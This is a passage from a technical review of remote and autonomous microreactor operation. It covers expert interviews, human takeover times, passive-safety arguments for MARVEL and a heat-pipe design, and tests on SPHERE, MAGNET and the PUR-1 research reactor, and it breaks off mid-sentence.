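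Oak Ridge's warning is a judgement, and the report offers no measurements to support it. A simple formula shows what it depends on:

uncorrected errors per year = N × p × (1 − c)

The expected number of uncorrected harmful decisions per year is N × p × (1 − c), where N is the number of decisions the software makes in a year, p is the chance that a decision is harmful, and c is the chance that a person corrects a harmful decision in time. As an example with invented numbers, suppose limited automation makes 100 decisions a year, 1 percent of them are harmful, and a person corrects 90 percent of those in time. That leaves 0.1 uncorrected harmful decisions per year. If a more autonomous controller makes 5,000 decisions a year, 0.1 percent of them are harmful, and a person corrects half of those in time, then 2.5 go uncorrected per year, 25 times as many, even though each decision is one-tenth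 as likely to be harmful.

This comparison supports Oak Ridge's warning, but it leaves out the errors of the people the software replaces. In the first case, people make the other 4,900 decisions. If 0.1 percent of those are harmful and nobody corrects them, they add 4.9 errors per year, for a total of 5.0, and the more autonomous reactor has fewer errors. The result therefore depends on how often software and people make harmful decisions in the same situations, and on how many of the software's errors a person would catch. Neither report provides those figures.

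### What five experts told Sandia

The NRC funded Sandia's study to find out how smaller crews would affect microreactors. In November 2019, Fleming and colleagues interviewed five experts in three sessions. Three worked at the NRC and took part together, one worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, and one led a microreactor project at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers asked what people would do from day to day, which emergencies might arise, how a person could step in, and what it would take to certify a fully autonomous reactor. They also reviewed the NRC's guidance and research on automation.

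The experts agreed that designs were becoming more autonomous and that operators would mainly monitor them. They disagreed about whether an emergency would require an immediate human response.

The Los Alamos expert had great confidence in the physics. When researchers working on Kilopower, a small space reactor, turned off all active cooling without a scram, the temperature fell. The expert thought an operator might need only a way to start and stop the reactor and a dial for its output. If the turbine of a reactor on Earth broke down, the operator would shut the reactor down, wait about a week and ship it back.

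The expert from the Electric Power Research Institute thought human monitoring of an autonomous reactor was redundant, and pointed out that shielding already separates today's operators from the core.

The NRC staff were more cautious. They thought that microreactor operators would have little to do and that staffing rules written for large plants would be impractical for microreactors. But they said it would be hard to verify developers' claims without more information. They were more concerned about software and mechanical parts than about the physics, especially where active equipment relied on complex control logic with no human backup.

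A controller that gives wrong commands while output stays normal is much harder for an operator to catch than a broken turbine, which is easy to recognise because the electricity stops. The controller failure is also closer to what concerned the NRC staff.

A group of five can show where informed people disagree, but it is too small to show how common each view is. All five worked on the design or regulation of advanced reactors, and none worked for a company that runs power plants.

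Fleming and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators take five steps:

1. Describe how the reactor will operate from the operator's point of view.
2. Set out what the system has to do and the states it can enter.
3. Identify where a person has to intervene, using STPA to find the hazards.
4. Choose the level of automation for each of those points, going back to step 3 as needed.
5. Work out what the operator's displays and controls have to provide.

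The order of the steps is the most useful part of this advice, because a developer who starts with a target of no staff on site has already answered step 4 and may then define the human tasks to fit that target. The researchers also note that the NRC's existing review methods concentrate on manual actions. Microreactor operators may perform few of these, so reviewers may need a new way to evaluate how well people monitor a reactor remotely.

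### What the fallback plans contain

In the automation scale that Stevens and colleagues present, the operator is the fallback at levels 2 and 3. At level 5, nobody is on site, but a remote supervisor can send broad commands when necessary if communication is two-way. If it is one-way, the supervisor can only watch, and nobody can take over until someone reaches the site.

Stevens and colleagues are undecided about whether a remote centre needs to be able to shut the reactor down in an emergency. They first question the need, since passive safety should prevent a meltdown. Later they say that operators should be able to send a shutdown command as quickly as possible, and suggest at least three separate channels, for normal control, safety and monitoring. The second position is sounder, because passive safety does not protect the reactor against every kind of damage a faulty controller could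 cause.

The 2024 journal article *Opportunities, Challenges, and Research Needs for Remote Microreactor Operations* includes contingencies for abnormal events during remote operation in its stated scope. The abstract of the earlier version also states that the paper will identify such contingencies, but that version lists none.

More concrete plans came from the NRC and Idaho after a workshop with the industry in early 2024. Hughes Green and colleagues describe two hypothetical forms of remote operation. In one, the site has a full control room and staff who can take over. In the other, it has only limited controls, such as an emergency shutdown panel, and staff may travel there as needed. The panel can back up the remote centre only when someone is on site to use it.

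Losing the reactor's readings is a particular problem for the second arrangement. Hughes Green and colleagues suggest backup networks, and note that losing remote monitoring and control could be a safety concern if the plant relies on an operator to limit an accident. If readings and commands used separate channels, an operator who lost the readings could still send a shutdown command. If every channel failed, the on-site equipment would have to follow a rule engineers had set in advance, such as lowering the power after eight hours without contact.

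A frozen display can be more dangerous than a blank one, because it keeps showing old readings that look normal. The display should show the age of each reading and raise an alarm when new data stop arriving.

The studies define human fallback in quite different ways:

| Study | Planned human fallback | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ramuhalli and Cetiner | An operator whose commands the controller ranks with its own decisions | Requirements and concepts |
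| Stevens and colleagues | An operator at levels 2 and 3, then a supervisor on site or at a remote centre | Review of research needs |
| Fleming and colleagues | A person who acts before passive safety stops working | Interviews and literature review |
| Hughes Green and colleagues | A local crew, or travelling staff with a shutdown panel | Analysis of hypothetical sites |

None of these four studies tested whether a person could take over. The NAMAC experiments tested a system meant to advise operators, but they measured the quality of its forecasts and recommendations, not how an operator would respond to them.

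### Long periods of watching

Psychologists call perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next "situation awareness". In a heat-pipe reactor, the operator would have to notice that one temperature is rising, recognise that a pipe may have failed, and expect the neighbouring pipes to carry more heat.

A remote operator cannot hear a pump or feel a vibration. Hughes Green and colleagues expect designers to compensate with video and extra sensors, and think the operator's awareness may change without necessarily getting worse. But more data can't replace a colleague on site who looks behind a panel and finds something nobody thought to measure.

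Fleming and colleagues cite what the psychologist Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about its state and the less likely they are to take over successfully. Morrow and Hughes Green describe long periods of low engagement followed by a sudden rise in mental workload when something goes wrong. They say this already happens in current operations and expect it to be more pronounced in advanced reactors. Operators can also trust the automation too much or too little, and they lose skills they rarely use.

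In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, asks whether analysts can keep assuming that people will be able to intervene after a long time spent only monitoring. Bye also asks whether a generation that has only ever monitored would have the skill to intervene.

Both articles give warnings and open questions but no measured takeover times. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, notes that there are no reliable operating data yet to support the assumption that these reactors need fewer operators.

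A simulator experiment could measure the effect directly. One group of operators would watch a quiet plant for several hours while another ran it by hand. Both would then face the same unannounced fault, and researchers would record how long each group took to notice, diagnose and respond to it. They could also pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask the operators what state the reactor was in. The NRC's test facility already uses a simplified simulator from Idaho that displays several reactors at once.

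### One operator for several reactors

When reactors share a centre, each operator gets more practice. Suppose each reactor needs a human takeover once every ten years, and five people take turns at one post. With one reactor, each person would face a real takeover about once every 50 years. With 20 reactors, it would be about once every two and a half years. Even that is rare, so operators would still have to practise on a simulator.

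Bye suggests keeping operators alert with an AI adviser that randomly mixes good and bad advice, so that they have to check all of it. He calls this a "wild idea". It might work well in training, but in a real control room it would add deliberate errors to the accidental ones, and an operator in a hurry might act on one.

Operators who share their attention among several reactors have a heavier workload and risk acting on the wrong one. Hughes Green and colleagues cite research on remote air traffic control and shipping in which operators had significant difficulty handling several locations at once. They suggest that displays should help operators tell reactors apart. The displays at the centre and the site should still use the same colours and terms, so that a crew taking over does not misread the plant's state.

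Naranjo de Candido and colleagues estimate that each reactor would need 96 hours of remote attention per year. At that rate, 20 reactors would need 1,920 hours. If one operator were on duty at all times, that would fill 22 percent of the year's 8,760 hours. If calls for attention came at random, about one in five would come while the operator was already dealing with another reactor.

With 100 reactors, the total is 9,600 hours, more than one person on duty could cover even without a break. Yet one such post reaches the planned ratio of one monitor to 20 reactors at about 100 reactors. The ratio covers the average cost of labour but leaves no spare attention for an emergency. An operator could interrupt routine work to handle one urgent fault, but could not handle urgent faults at several reactors at once.

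### Can anyone get there in time?

Some problems need a person at the site, however good the remote centre is. Fleming and colleagues group them by how long passive safety keeps working without help:

| When someone has to act | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Practically never | No one needs to be available |
| After about 24 hours | People who bring equipment from elsewhere |
| After several hours | People at the site, with equipment stored there |
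| Soon after the event | Trained people already at the site, with a simple action |

The researchers based the times on industry guidance written after the 2011 Fukushima accident. That guidance assumes that extra staff start to arrive within 6 hours, that equipment stored on site takes over at about 8 hours, and that equipment from elsewhere arrives after at least 24 hours. The researchers warn that help may take considerably longer to reach a remote microreactor.

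A person can prevent the damage only if

notice + diagnose + decide + travel + repair < time the plant allows

In this invented example, a microreactor has scrammed and snow is blocking the duct that brings in cooling air. The core is at 650°C and warms by 5°C per hour, so it reaches its 725°C limit after 15 hours. Someone has to clear the duct by hand. The first column is for a site with staff present, the second for a site with a crew six hours away, and the third for an Arctic site that a crew needs a full day to reach.

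| Step | Staff on site | Crew 6 hours away | Crew 24 hours away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.25 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Diagnose | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Decide | 0.25 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Travel | 0 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Clear the duct | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 2 hours | 9.5 hours | 27.5 hours |
| Time to spare | 13 hours | 5.5 hours | None: 12.5 hours late |

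Diagnosis takes longer from the centre because nobody can go outside and look at the duct.

The crew six hours away succeeds, but its margin depends on the sensors. If a drifting thermometer hides the warming for another six hours, the total rises to 15.5 hours and the crew arrives too late. The centre could cut the total to 13.5 hours by sending the crew at the first alarm and diagnosing the fault during the journey, though some trips would be wasted.

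Even if help leaves at once, the response at the Arctic site still takes 25.5 hours. Training someone who lives an hour away to clear the duct would be better, reducing the original total to 4.5 hours. This would work for a simple task with a fixed procedure, but not for an unfamiliar fault that an expert must diagnose on site.

Faster events leave too little time for a person to intervene, whether on site or remote. In the earlier drum example, the core can reach its limit in 25 seconds, so only automatic protection or a physical limit on the drums is reliable.

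A developer should also plan around the crew's journey time in bad winter weather, rather than the average, and assume that the centre learns of the problem late. The storm that fills the duct with snow may ground the crew's aircraft and cut the link to the centre, so the worst values in the table could occur together.

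## How far can the reactor's own physics replace an operator?

If a reactor stays safe without help, waiting a day for a crew to arrive costs money but does not create a danger. Most plans for running reactors with few or no people rely on this idea. The remote-operation scores of Culler and colleagues, for example, assume that local controls keep the reactor safe. The NRC similarly says that microreactors may automate more functions than earlier plants, sometimes with the operators elsewhere, because they have passive safety features and contain little nuclear material.

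Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. If the core overheats, the chain reaction weakens or stops without a command.
2. The core then loses its remaining heat without pumps, electricity or people.
3. The controller cannot give a command that overwhelms these effects.
4. An overheated core is the only way the reactor could seriously harm anyone.

If all four are true, a control failure reduces output but not safety. Whether they are true depends on the design. The most detailed evidence comes from MARVEL, which is a very easy case because it produces only 85 kilowatts of heat.

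### Does the chain reaction stop by itself?

Temperature feedback limits a reactor's power, but it does not switch the reactor off. If a core loses its cooling, it warms and its power drops. As the core cools again, the power recovers until it matches the heat the core is losing.

Parisi (2024), in *MARVEL Technology Review Thermal-hydraulic & Safety Basis*, simulated a failure in which all four of MARVEL's engines stopped removing heat and nothing scrammed the reactor. The power fell below the 4.8 kilowatts that escape through the outer vessel and stayed there for 24 hours. It then settled at about that level, or 6 percent of full power. The core stayed well below its temperature limits, but the chain reaction continued.

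Stopping the chain reaction for good requires a neutron absorber. In many designs, a magnet or clutch holds an absorber rod above the core, and gravity pulls the rod in when the current stops. A blackout cuts the current automatically, but if a controller is slowly overheating the core, the reactor protection system or a person has to cut it.

The rod must also absorb enough neutrons to keep a cold core shut down. If the feedback is −2 pcm per degree, a rod worth 1,000 pcm stops the chain reaction in a core at 700°C. But cooling the core by 500 degrees adds 1,000 pcm of reactivity, which cancels the rod's effect, and the reaction can restart.

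*MARVEL Hazard Evaluation* (Patterson, 2023) reports that MARVEL's central rod can stop the hot reactor in every credible accident but cannot hold it shut down indefinitely. The four control drums keep it shut down. When the protection system releases the drums, return mechanisms turn them inwards. Any one drum can stop the hot reactor, even with the other three at their outer stops and the rod withdrawn. There is little experience with drums that must make both slow adjustments and fast scrams. Crawford, speaking for the MARVEL team in *Nuclear News*, knew of only one earlier drum design with a scram, a space reactor that ran for 43 days.

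### Decay heat in a 10-megawatt core

A common approximation for decay heat is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a core that has produced 10 megawatts of heat for three years, T is about 95 million. One minute after shutdown, the formula gives

0.066 × (0.441 − 0.025) ≈ 0.027

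or 2.7 percent of full power.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 270 kilowatts |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 110 kilowatts |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 51 kilowatts |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 29 kilowatts |

More detailed methods give somewhat higher values for the first minutes.

Although these are small fractions of full power, the core releases about 5,900 megajoules over the first day. Suppose it takes 10 megajoules to warm the core and the structures around it by one degree. If no heat escaped, they would be 590 degrees hotter after a day. If the vessel lost a steady 100 kilowatts, they would warm by only 17 degrees in the first hour and a half and then start to cool. If debris in an air duct reduced the loss to 20 kilowatts, they would be more than 400 degrees hotter after a day. A real vessel loses more heat as it gets hotter, so the actual rise would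 be smaller. The second premise therefore depends on an open air path as well as on physics.

MARVEL has a far larger margin. By the same formula, its decay heat falls within seconds of a shutdown to less than the 4.8 kilowatts that its vessel normally loses. A 10-megawatt core with the same shape and power per litre would have about 118 times MARVEL's power but only 24 times its surface area, so each square metre would have to shed about five times as much heat.

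Patterson adds that MARVEL's passive cooling can remove heat only at decay levels. It works only if feedback or a scram has already reduced the power, so if the first premise failed, the second would fail too.

### How Idaho evaluated MARVEL's hazards

Patterson collected possible starting events from regulators' guidance and from safety documents for other reactors, then went through MARVEL's own systems asking how each part could fail. The main classes are:

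- small disturbances and unplanned shutdowns
- loss of heat removal
- loss of coolant flow
- loss of electrical power
- unwanted increases in reactivity
- coolant leaks
- outside events such as earthquakes, fires and dropped crane loads.

An event tree then traces 13 sequences, depending on whether the reactor controls its reactivity, removes its heat and contains its radioactive material. Patterson did not calculate probabilities for individual parts, and notes that reliability data for microreactors are lacking. The evaluation instead sorts events into four broad frequency categories, mostly a factor of 100 apart, and moves a sequence to a lower-frequency category for each additional failure it requires.

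| Failure | Categories moved |
|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | 1 |
| Active cooling | 1 |
| Operator fails to order a scram | 1 |
| Manual scram equipment | 2 |
| Temperature feedback | 2 |
| Passive cooling | 2 |

The evaluation thus trusts an operator about as much as it trusts automatic shutdown, and trusts physics more than either.

*MARVEL Documented Safety Analysis (DSA) Development Strategy and Results* (Gerstner, 2025) gives an example in which a drum turning outwards by mistake is "unlikely", meaning it is expected between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years. If the scram also fails, the sequence becomes "extremely unlikely". If active cooling fails too, its expected frequency falls below once in a million years.

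This calculation treats the failures as independent. One faulty autonomous controller could turn a control drum outward and stop the engines together, which would make the sequence about 100 times more frequent. For MARVEL the difference hardly matters, because the next stage of the analysis assumes that all active systems have failed.

In that stage, analysts simulated six accidents: too much power, loss of heat removal, loss of flow, loss of electricity, an earthquake and loss of coolant. They assumed that the protection system, scram and active cooling were all unavailable. Gerstner (2026), in *MARVEL Safety Analysis Strategy and Main Results*, reports that the core survives the overpower accident without damage or a release of radioactivity, and suggests that other developers could adopt the same strategy.

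Parisi's simulations show how the core survives when a drum jumps to its outer stop. They give reactivity in dollars. One dollar, roughly 700 pcm in a uranium-fuelled reactor, is the point at which the chain reaction can sustain itself without the small share of neutrons that emerge late, so power can rise extremely fast. At full power, the fault adds $0.40. Power peaks at 3.7 times normal after 12 seconds and settles within about 20 minutes at a higher level than before. From a cold start, the same fault adds $1.30 and power peaks at 34 times normal after two seconds, but the core starts so cool that the coolant system stays below 200°C.

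No operator could respond in two seconds, on site or anywhere else. In this accident, physics does something that a person never could.

The table gives the smallest margins that Parisi found between the simulated temperatures and their limits, all without a scram.

| Accident | Fuel cladding | Fuel centre | Coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drum turns to its stop at full power | 18°C | 201°C | 100°C |
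| One drum turns to its stop from cold | 470°C | 620°C | 505°C |
| All engines stop removing heat | 118°C | 291°C | 125°C |
| All coolant flow is blocked | 9°C | 190°C | 160°C |

Nine degrees is less alarming than it looks, because the cladding limit of 764°C is the temperature at which the coolant would boil at atmospheric pressure. MARVEL runs at about three times that pressure, which raises the boiling point, and Patterson recommends a limit of 1,000°C for the cladding itself. Parisi also does not consider a complete blockage of all four coolant channels credible, and had already added allowances for uncertainty. Patterson (2024), in *MARVEL Documented Safety Analysis (DSA)*, gives a peak fuel temperature of 718°C for both loss of flow and loss of coolant, compared with 612°C in normal operation and a limit of 900°C.

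In another run, Parisi also blocked the air channel that carries heat away from the vessel. He found no safety concern in the first 24 hours, the period he reports. The response at the Arctic site in the earlier example took 27.5 hours, so his reported results don't cover the full response time.

The Department of Energy approved a preliminary safety analysis for the MARVEL microreactor in February 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Round Up* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports in *INL's MARVEL Microreactor Moves Forward With DOE Safety Approval* that the analysis covers the first experiment, which runs at almost no power. That experiment will produce too little decay heat to test the passive cooling.

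### What MARVEL still leaves to its operators

Gerstner concludes that the design can limit many severe accidents without operator action. Patterson's evaluation nevertheless gives people several jobs:

| Situation | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| Feedback has limited the power, but the drums have not turned in | Order a manual scram to stop the chain reaction |
| Debris blocks a small part of the core | Notice the drop in power and the changed temperatures, then consider a shutdown |
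| Start-up | Move all four drums outwards by about the same amount |
| After a scram | Restart the stopped engines slowly, so that the metal does not cool too fast |

The start-up rule matters most for the third premise. Physical stops limit how far each drum can turn, and relays prevent more than one drum from turning outward uncontrolled at the same time. But the reactivity that one runaway drum can add also depends on where the drums stood when the reactor became critical. If operators started the reactor with three drums turned far outward and the fourth fully in, the fourth could still add a lot of reactivity if it later turned outward by mistake. An autonomous controller would have to follow the same rule, and a developer would have to show what happens if it did not. The relays alone might not stop faulty software from turning the drums outward one after another, so the analysis would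 also have to cover their combined effect.

Patterson lists the manual scram switches as safety equipment. If a developer moved them to a remote centre, they would probably fall into Class 5 of the scheme by Oncken and colleagues, who doubt that class is feasible under present US rules. An unattended MARVEL would need another way to finish the shutdown.

### A heat-pipe design with less time to spare

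*Insights in the safety analysis of an early microreactor design* (Antonello, Buongiorno and Zio, 2023) studies a transportable, semi-autonomous reactor designed at MIT. The reactor produces 5 megawatts of heat, about 60 times as much as MARVEL, and uses sodium heat pipes for cooling.

The researchers searched for hazards with the accident model behind STPA, simulated how the reactor would behave in the resulting scenarios, and used a logic diagram to turn the results into risk estimates that change as an accident develops. The method does not need operating experience, so it suits a design that nobody has built.

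Antonello and colleagues found two main weaknesses. The first is the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. This design uses yttrium hydride, a metal that holds hydrogen but can release it when overheated. The second is that the heat pipes can lose sodium and stop carrying heat out of the core. For sodium loss, the researchers calculated a "grace time", the period in which operators can still prevent unacceptable consequences.

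The project's final report, *Flexible Siting Criteria and Staff Minimization for Micro-Reactors* (Buongiorno, 2022), compares the maximum moderator temperature for scrams delayed by 1, 35, 70 and 100 seconds. Each delay has a range of possible temperatures, so the analysts can estimate the chance of exceeding a limit.

A remote operator might manage to scram the reactor within 100 seconds if an alarm gave a clear instruction. In the earlier blocked-duct example, the centre took half an hour just to notice the problem. For this design, the protection system would have to scram the reactor, and the grace time for a human to act is useful mainly as a backup. By contrast, MARVEL's simulations include no scram.

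The models for heat-pipe reactors are also less mature. *Assessment of microreactor safety analysis challenges*, from Oak Ridge, says that expertise in heat-pipe reactor accidents is lacking compared with expertise in accidents at other advanced reactors. Bajorek and Zaki (2026), in *Heat pipe cooled microreactor applications using BlueCRAB*, expect large safety margins, partly because heat pipes work passively, but say the reactors are challenging to simulate because they are so new.

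### Which accidents should a microreactor be able to withstand?

A licensing-basis event is an accident or upset that a regulator uses to judge a design. Huning, Arndt and Christensen, in *An Introduction to Microreactor Licensing Basis Events*, from Oak Ridge and Idaho, suggest a starting list. Some events apply to every type of reactor, including unwanted reactivity, loss of flow, overcooling, a complete loss of electricity, earthquakes, and transport accidents before and after operation. Others belong to one type:

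- A heat-pipe reactor can lose one pipe or several.
- A gas-cooled reactor can lose its pressure and its forced cooling together.
- A molten-salt reactor can spill its salt.

A controller failure would enter this list through its effects, as unwanted reactivity, for example, or overcooling.

Developers can choose which events to analyse by estimating probabilities, or they can analyse one accident severe enough to cover all the others. That accident can be the "maximum credible accident", the worst that could realistically happen, or a "maximum hypothetical accident", which need not be realistic. Huning and colleagues note that neither needs a full probability calculation. This is attractive for an autonomous reactor because nobody knows how often a learned controller would make a dangerous mistake. The developer does not need to know that frequency if even an unrealistic accident gives people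 an acceptably low dose.

Huning and colleagues warn that a small reactor's safety margin may disappear because the public is closer. Patterson estimates that if every barrier at MARVEL failed, the dose would be 27.5 rem in the control room 770 metres away and 2.65 rem for the public 6 kilometres away. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. Buongiorno's project looked at reactors for hospitals, airports and data centres in cities, where 6 kilometres of empty land is not available.

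### Where the argument is weakest

The second premise does not hold for a design with active safety systems. If cooling after a shutdown needs a pump, a fan or a valve that has to open, then safety again depends on power supplies, control logic and people. Larger reactors are more likely to need such equipment. Huning and colleagues include a 50-megawatt gas-cooled concept in their survey of microreactors. By the formula above, it would still produce about 560 kilowatts of heat one hour after shutdown.

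Slow damage is harder to spot because no temperature has to cross a limit. In the earlier example, a drifting thermometer led the controller to run the core slightly hotter each month, and feedback does not correct such an error. Frequent power changes can also cause damage. When Parisi simulated a cut from 100 to 75 percent power and back over two and a half hours, the metal around the coolant changed temperature at up to 54.5°C per hour. Patterson's possible causes of coolant leaks include fatigue from repeated stress and creep, the slow stretching of hot metal. A controller could therefore wear out the barriers that the safety argument depends on without triggering a scram. Inspections could find the damage, but an unattended site has fewer inspections.

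On the road, a reactor may lack the air ducts and shielding that protect it on site. The Los Alamos expert interviewed by Sandia suggested waiting about a week after a breakdown and then shipping the reactor back. After a week, a 10-megawatt core that had run for three years would still give off 29 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 15 large electric heaters, which its transport container would have to shed. If the truck ended up in a river, water could enter the core, slow more neutrons and raise the reactivity.

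Earthquakes can break the structure that passive safety depends on. MARVEL is designed to withstand an earthquake expected at most once in 2,500 years. Patterson describes a stronger earthquake in which the building and crane fall onto the reactor and squeeze the core together. This adds so much reactivity that the core breaks apart violently, and temperature feedback would not prevent it.

MARVEL also contains about 120 kilograms of sodium-potassium alloy, which burns and reacts violently with water. A leak could injure workers even if the fuel stayed cool, so the fourth premise is not strictly true either.

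That premise also leaves out people who need the reactor's output, such as those in an Arctic town or in a hospital whose backup generator fails to start. The backup source at such a site would have to cover essential needs and have enough fuel to last until a crew can restart the reactor. Any cost comparison with a staffed plant should include this backup source.

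## What have tests on real equipment shown?

Most of the error rates and safety margins reported so far come from simulations. Real equipment has quirks that simulators leave out, such as thermometers that disagree when nothing is wrong. Idaho National Laboratory and its partners have tested parts of remote and autonomous operation on two electrically heated rigs, SPHERE and MAGNET, and on PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University.

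### SPHERE: watching one heat pipe from another computer

SPHERE (Single Primary Heat Extraction and Removal Emulator) imitates a small piece of a heat-pipe reactor. Six electric heaters replace the nuclear fuel. They sit in a steel block around one end of a single sodium heat pipe, and a water-cooled device removes the heat at the other end. In *Development and Demonstration Testbed for the Remote Operations and Monitoring of Microreactors*, Oncken, Stevens and colleagues (2024) describe connecting the rig to a network as a first step towards testing Idaho's two-twin certifier.

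The rig's own control computer held the heaters at a series of targets between 600 and 675°C, moving from one to the next at 60°C per hour. Once a second, it sent readings from the rig's sensors, including 43 thermometers, over a local cable to a second computer, which displayed them. The remote part of the test was limited to this monitoring, and the researchers left remote commands to a later experiment.

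They then introduced a fault by cutting power to two heaters, first by 30 percent and then by 70 percent. The table compares thermometers on three faces of the block (B, C and D) with one on a fourth face (A). Faces B and C are on the side where the researchers expected the block to cool.

| Power of the two heaters | B minus A | C minus A | D minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5°C | 2.7°C | 4.0°C |
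| Cut by 30% | −2.2°C | 0.4°C | 4.4°C |
| Cut by 70% | −5.5°C | −2.2°C | 4.9°C |

The smaller fault, a 30 percent cut, was hard to detect. A program that flagged any thermometer reading more than 3 degrees from A's would have missed the changes at B and C, and would have flagged D even when the rig was working normally. The four other heaters were still following their temperature target, which probably hid part of the effect.

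Comparing each thermometer with its own healthy reading works better. By that measure, B fell by 2.7 degrees after the first cut and by 6 degrees after the second. These thermometers are accurate only to within about 4.5 degrees at 600°C, so Oncken and colleagues concluded that an operator could not be sure the first change was real.

That may be too pessimistic for a new thermometer. Some of the 4.5 degrees is a steady offset, which cancels when engineers compare a thermometer with its own past readings. But the comparison becomes less accurate as the thermometer drifts. A drift of 2 degrees a month, as in the earlier example, would produce a false change of 2.7 degrees in about six weeks.

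A vote would not have resolved the question either, because A and D behaved one way and B and C the other. The researchers suggest using sensors from elsewhere on the rig. SPHERE has many, but a core with 600 heat pipes would need 25,800 thermometers to have as many per pipe.

The test also included a deliberately unsuitable sensor, a strain gauge rated to only 500°C. Its readings give developers an example of data from a badly chosen instrument, but no software had to detect the problem during the test. The digital twins were unfinished. Idaho planned to replay the recorded data through the certifier first, then let a remote centre send commands to SPHERE.

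### MAGNET: forecasting a temperature and acting on it

MAGNET (Microreactor Agile Non-nuclear Experimental Testbed) is a larger rig that also uses electric heaters and heat pipes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Idaho's researchers built its digital twin from sensor data and used machine learning to forecast heat-pipe temperatures. During the test, when a forecast approached an unfavourable limit, the twin adjusted the heat pipe's temperature by itself.

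The report gives no temperatures, forecast errors or response times, and does not mention a deliberate sensor fault or any role for an operator in the test. The test is evidence that a learned forecast can be used to control real heaters, but the report gives no basis for estimating how reliably.

Idaho has also studied predictive control for heat pipes. A predictive controller uses a model to forecast the results of several possible series of commands and chooses the series with the lowest cost. A typical cost is

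J = sum of (forecast temperature − target)² + λ × sum of (change in power)²

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises abrupt changes in heater power. The number λ sets their relative weight. The controller carries out only the first command in the series, takes new readings and repeats the calculation.

*Development and assessment of a model predictive controller* (2023) compares three kinds of model for controlling the temperature of one heat pipe: a linear formula, a neural network, and a formula that predicts the next temperature from earlier temperatures and inputs. It also examines the effects of biased or noisy inputs.

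Forecasting does not correct a biased temperature reading. If the reading were too low, as with the drifting thermometer in the earlier example, the controller would keep the pipe too hot because every forecast would start from the wrong temperature.

Idaho National Laboratory has built another predictive controller using physics models of a single heat pipe and of a 37-pipe system. The larger model is useful because a failed pipe's heat passes to neighbouring pipes, an effect that SPHERE's single pipe cannot reproduce.

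### PUR-1: adjusting a real reactor from Idaho

PUR-1 has 16 fuel elements and three control rods in a pool of water about 5 metres deep. It produces roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). Purdue replaced the reactor's analogue controls with digital ones in 2019.

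In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced a demonstration with Purdue and the University of Illinois (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). It linked supercomputers in Idaho, Purdue's reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. To smooth out small fluctuations in the reactor's power, software calculated how an auxiliary rod should move and sent the instructions to Purdue. Nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand.

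The team began with an automatic "digital control loop" and then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the second stage included a learned controller. Idaho does not specify the type of loop. One likely candidate is a PID controller, which *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* lists among Purdue's options for moving the rod. Its command is

u = K_p × e + K_i × (accumulated e) + K_d × (rate of change of e)

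where e is the difference between the target and measured power, and engineers choose the three K values.

The announcement gives no power level or delay and mentions no deliberate fault. It therefore supports only the conclusion that remote software, including a learned controller, made small corrections to a real reactor's power during steady operation.

### Who could stop it?

The reactor's safety systems kept full control throughout, and the auxiliary rod limited what the remote software could do. Purdue's technical paper describes the rod, which contains indium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and is mounted on a motorised arm in the reactor pool. The rod makes only small changes in reactivity and has its own control system. The digital twin can send commands only to that system, and data leave the reactor's main control system through a one-way connection. A bad command could move the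 auxiliary rod to the wrong place, but it could not withdraw the reactor's three control rods.

The wider project team also included licensed operators. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads Purdue's work on the twin, lists two senior reactor operators and one reactor operator, including himself. Idaho does not say who was at the controls during the demonstration, but US rules require a licensed operator there whenever a reactor like PUR-1 runs, so the experiment still needed one even though no one had to move the rods by hand.

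Reflections from nearby objects caused false readings in the ultrasonic sensor that measured the auxiliary rod's position. Purdue repositioned the sensor and averaged its recent readings. Averaging steadies the measured position but adds a lag. When the rod moves at a constant speed, the average of ten readings taken a second apart is about 4.5 seconds behind.

### Delays and missing messages

The reactor's control system works in one-second cycles, so Purdue counts its twin as synchronised if the whole calculation takes less than a second. In separate tests, encrypting up to 2,000 signals and sending them from the reactor to the twin took an average of 390 milliseconds. That leaves 610 milliseconds for everything else. If a command took as long to travel back, 220 milliseconds would remain for calculating it.

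The programs that estimated power and the multiplication factor stayed within the 610 milliseconds. A three-dimensional map of neutrons in the core sometimes took longer, mainly because the computer needed time to draw it. Purdue can update the map less often without delaying the underlying calculation.

These figures do not give the delay on the route through Idaho and Virginia. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) links the demonstration to a reactor twin that Idaho developed with Idaho State University in 2023. According to Power Magazine, Idaho described its earlier system as "near real-time" because of network delays.

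A delay of a second would matter little in the earlier drum example, where the core warms by 1 degree per second. A lost connection is more serious. To cover short gaps, Purdue's twin uses a Kalman filter, which combines a forecast with each new reading:

new estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

For example, if the forecast is 6.50 kilowatts, the reading is 6.58 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 6.52. If no reading arrives, the filter uses the forecast as its new estimate. Purdue has used a model of the reactor's network to examine PID and predictive control during bursts of lost messages while the target power changed. Idaho does not report interrupting the link between the three sites.

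The filter can also raise an alarm when a reading is too far from the forecast. For one signal, the basic test is

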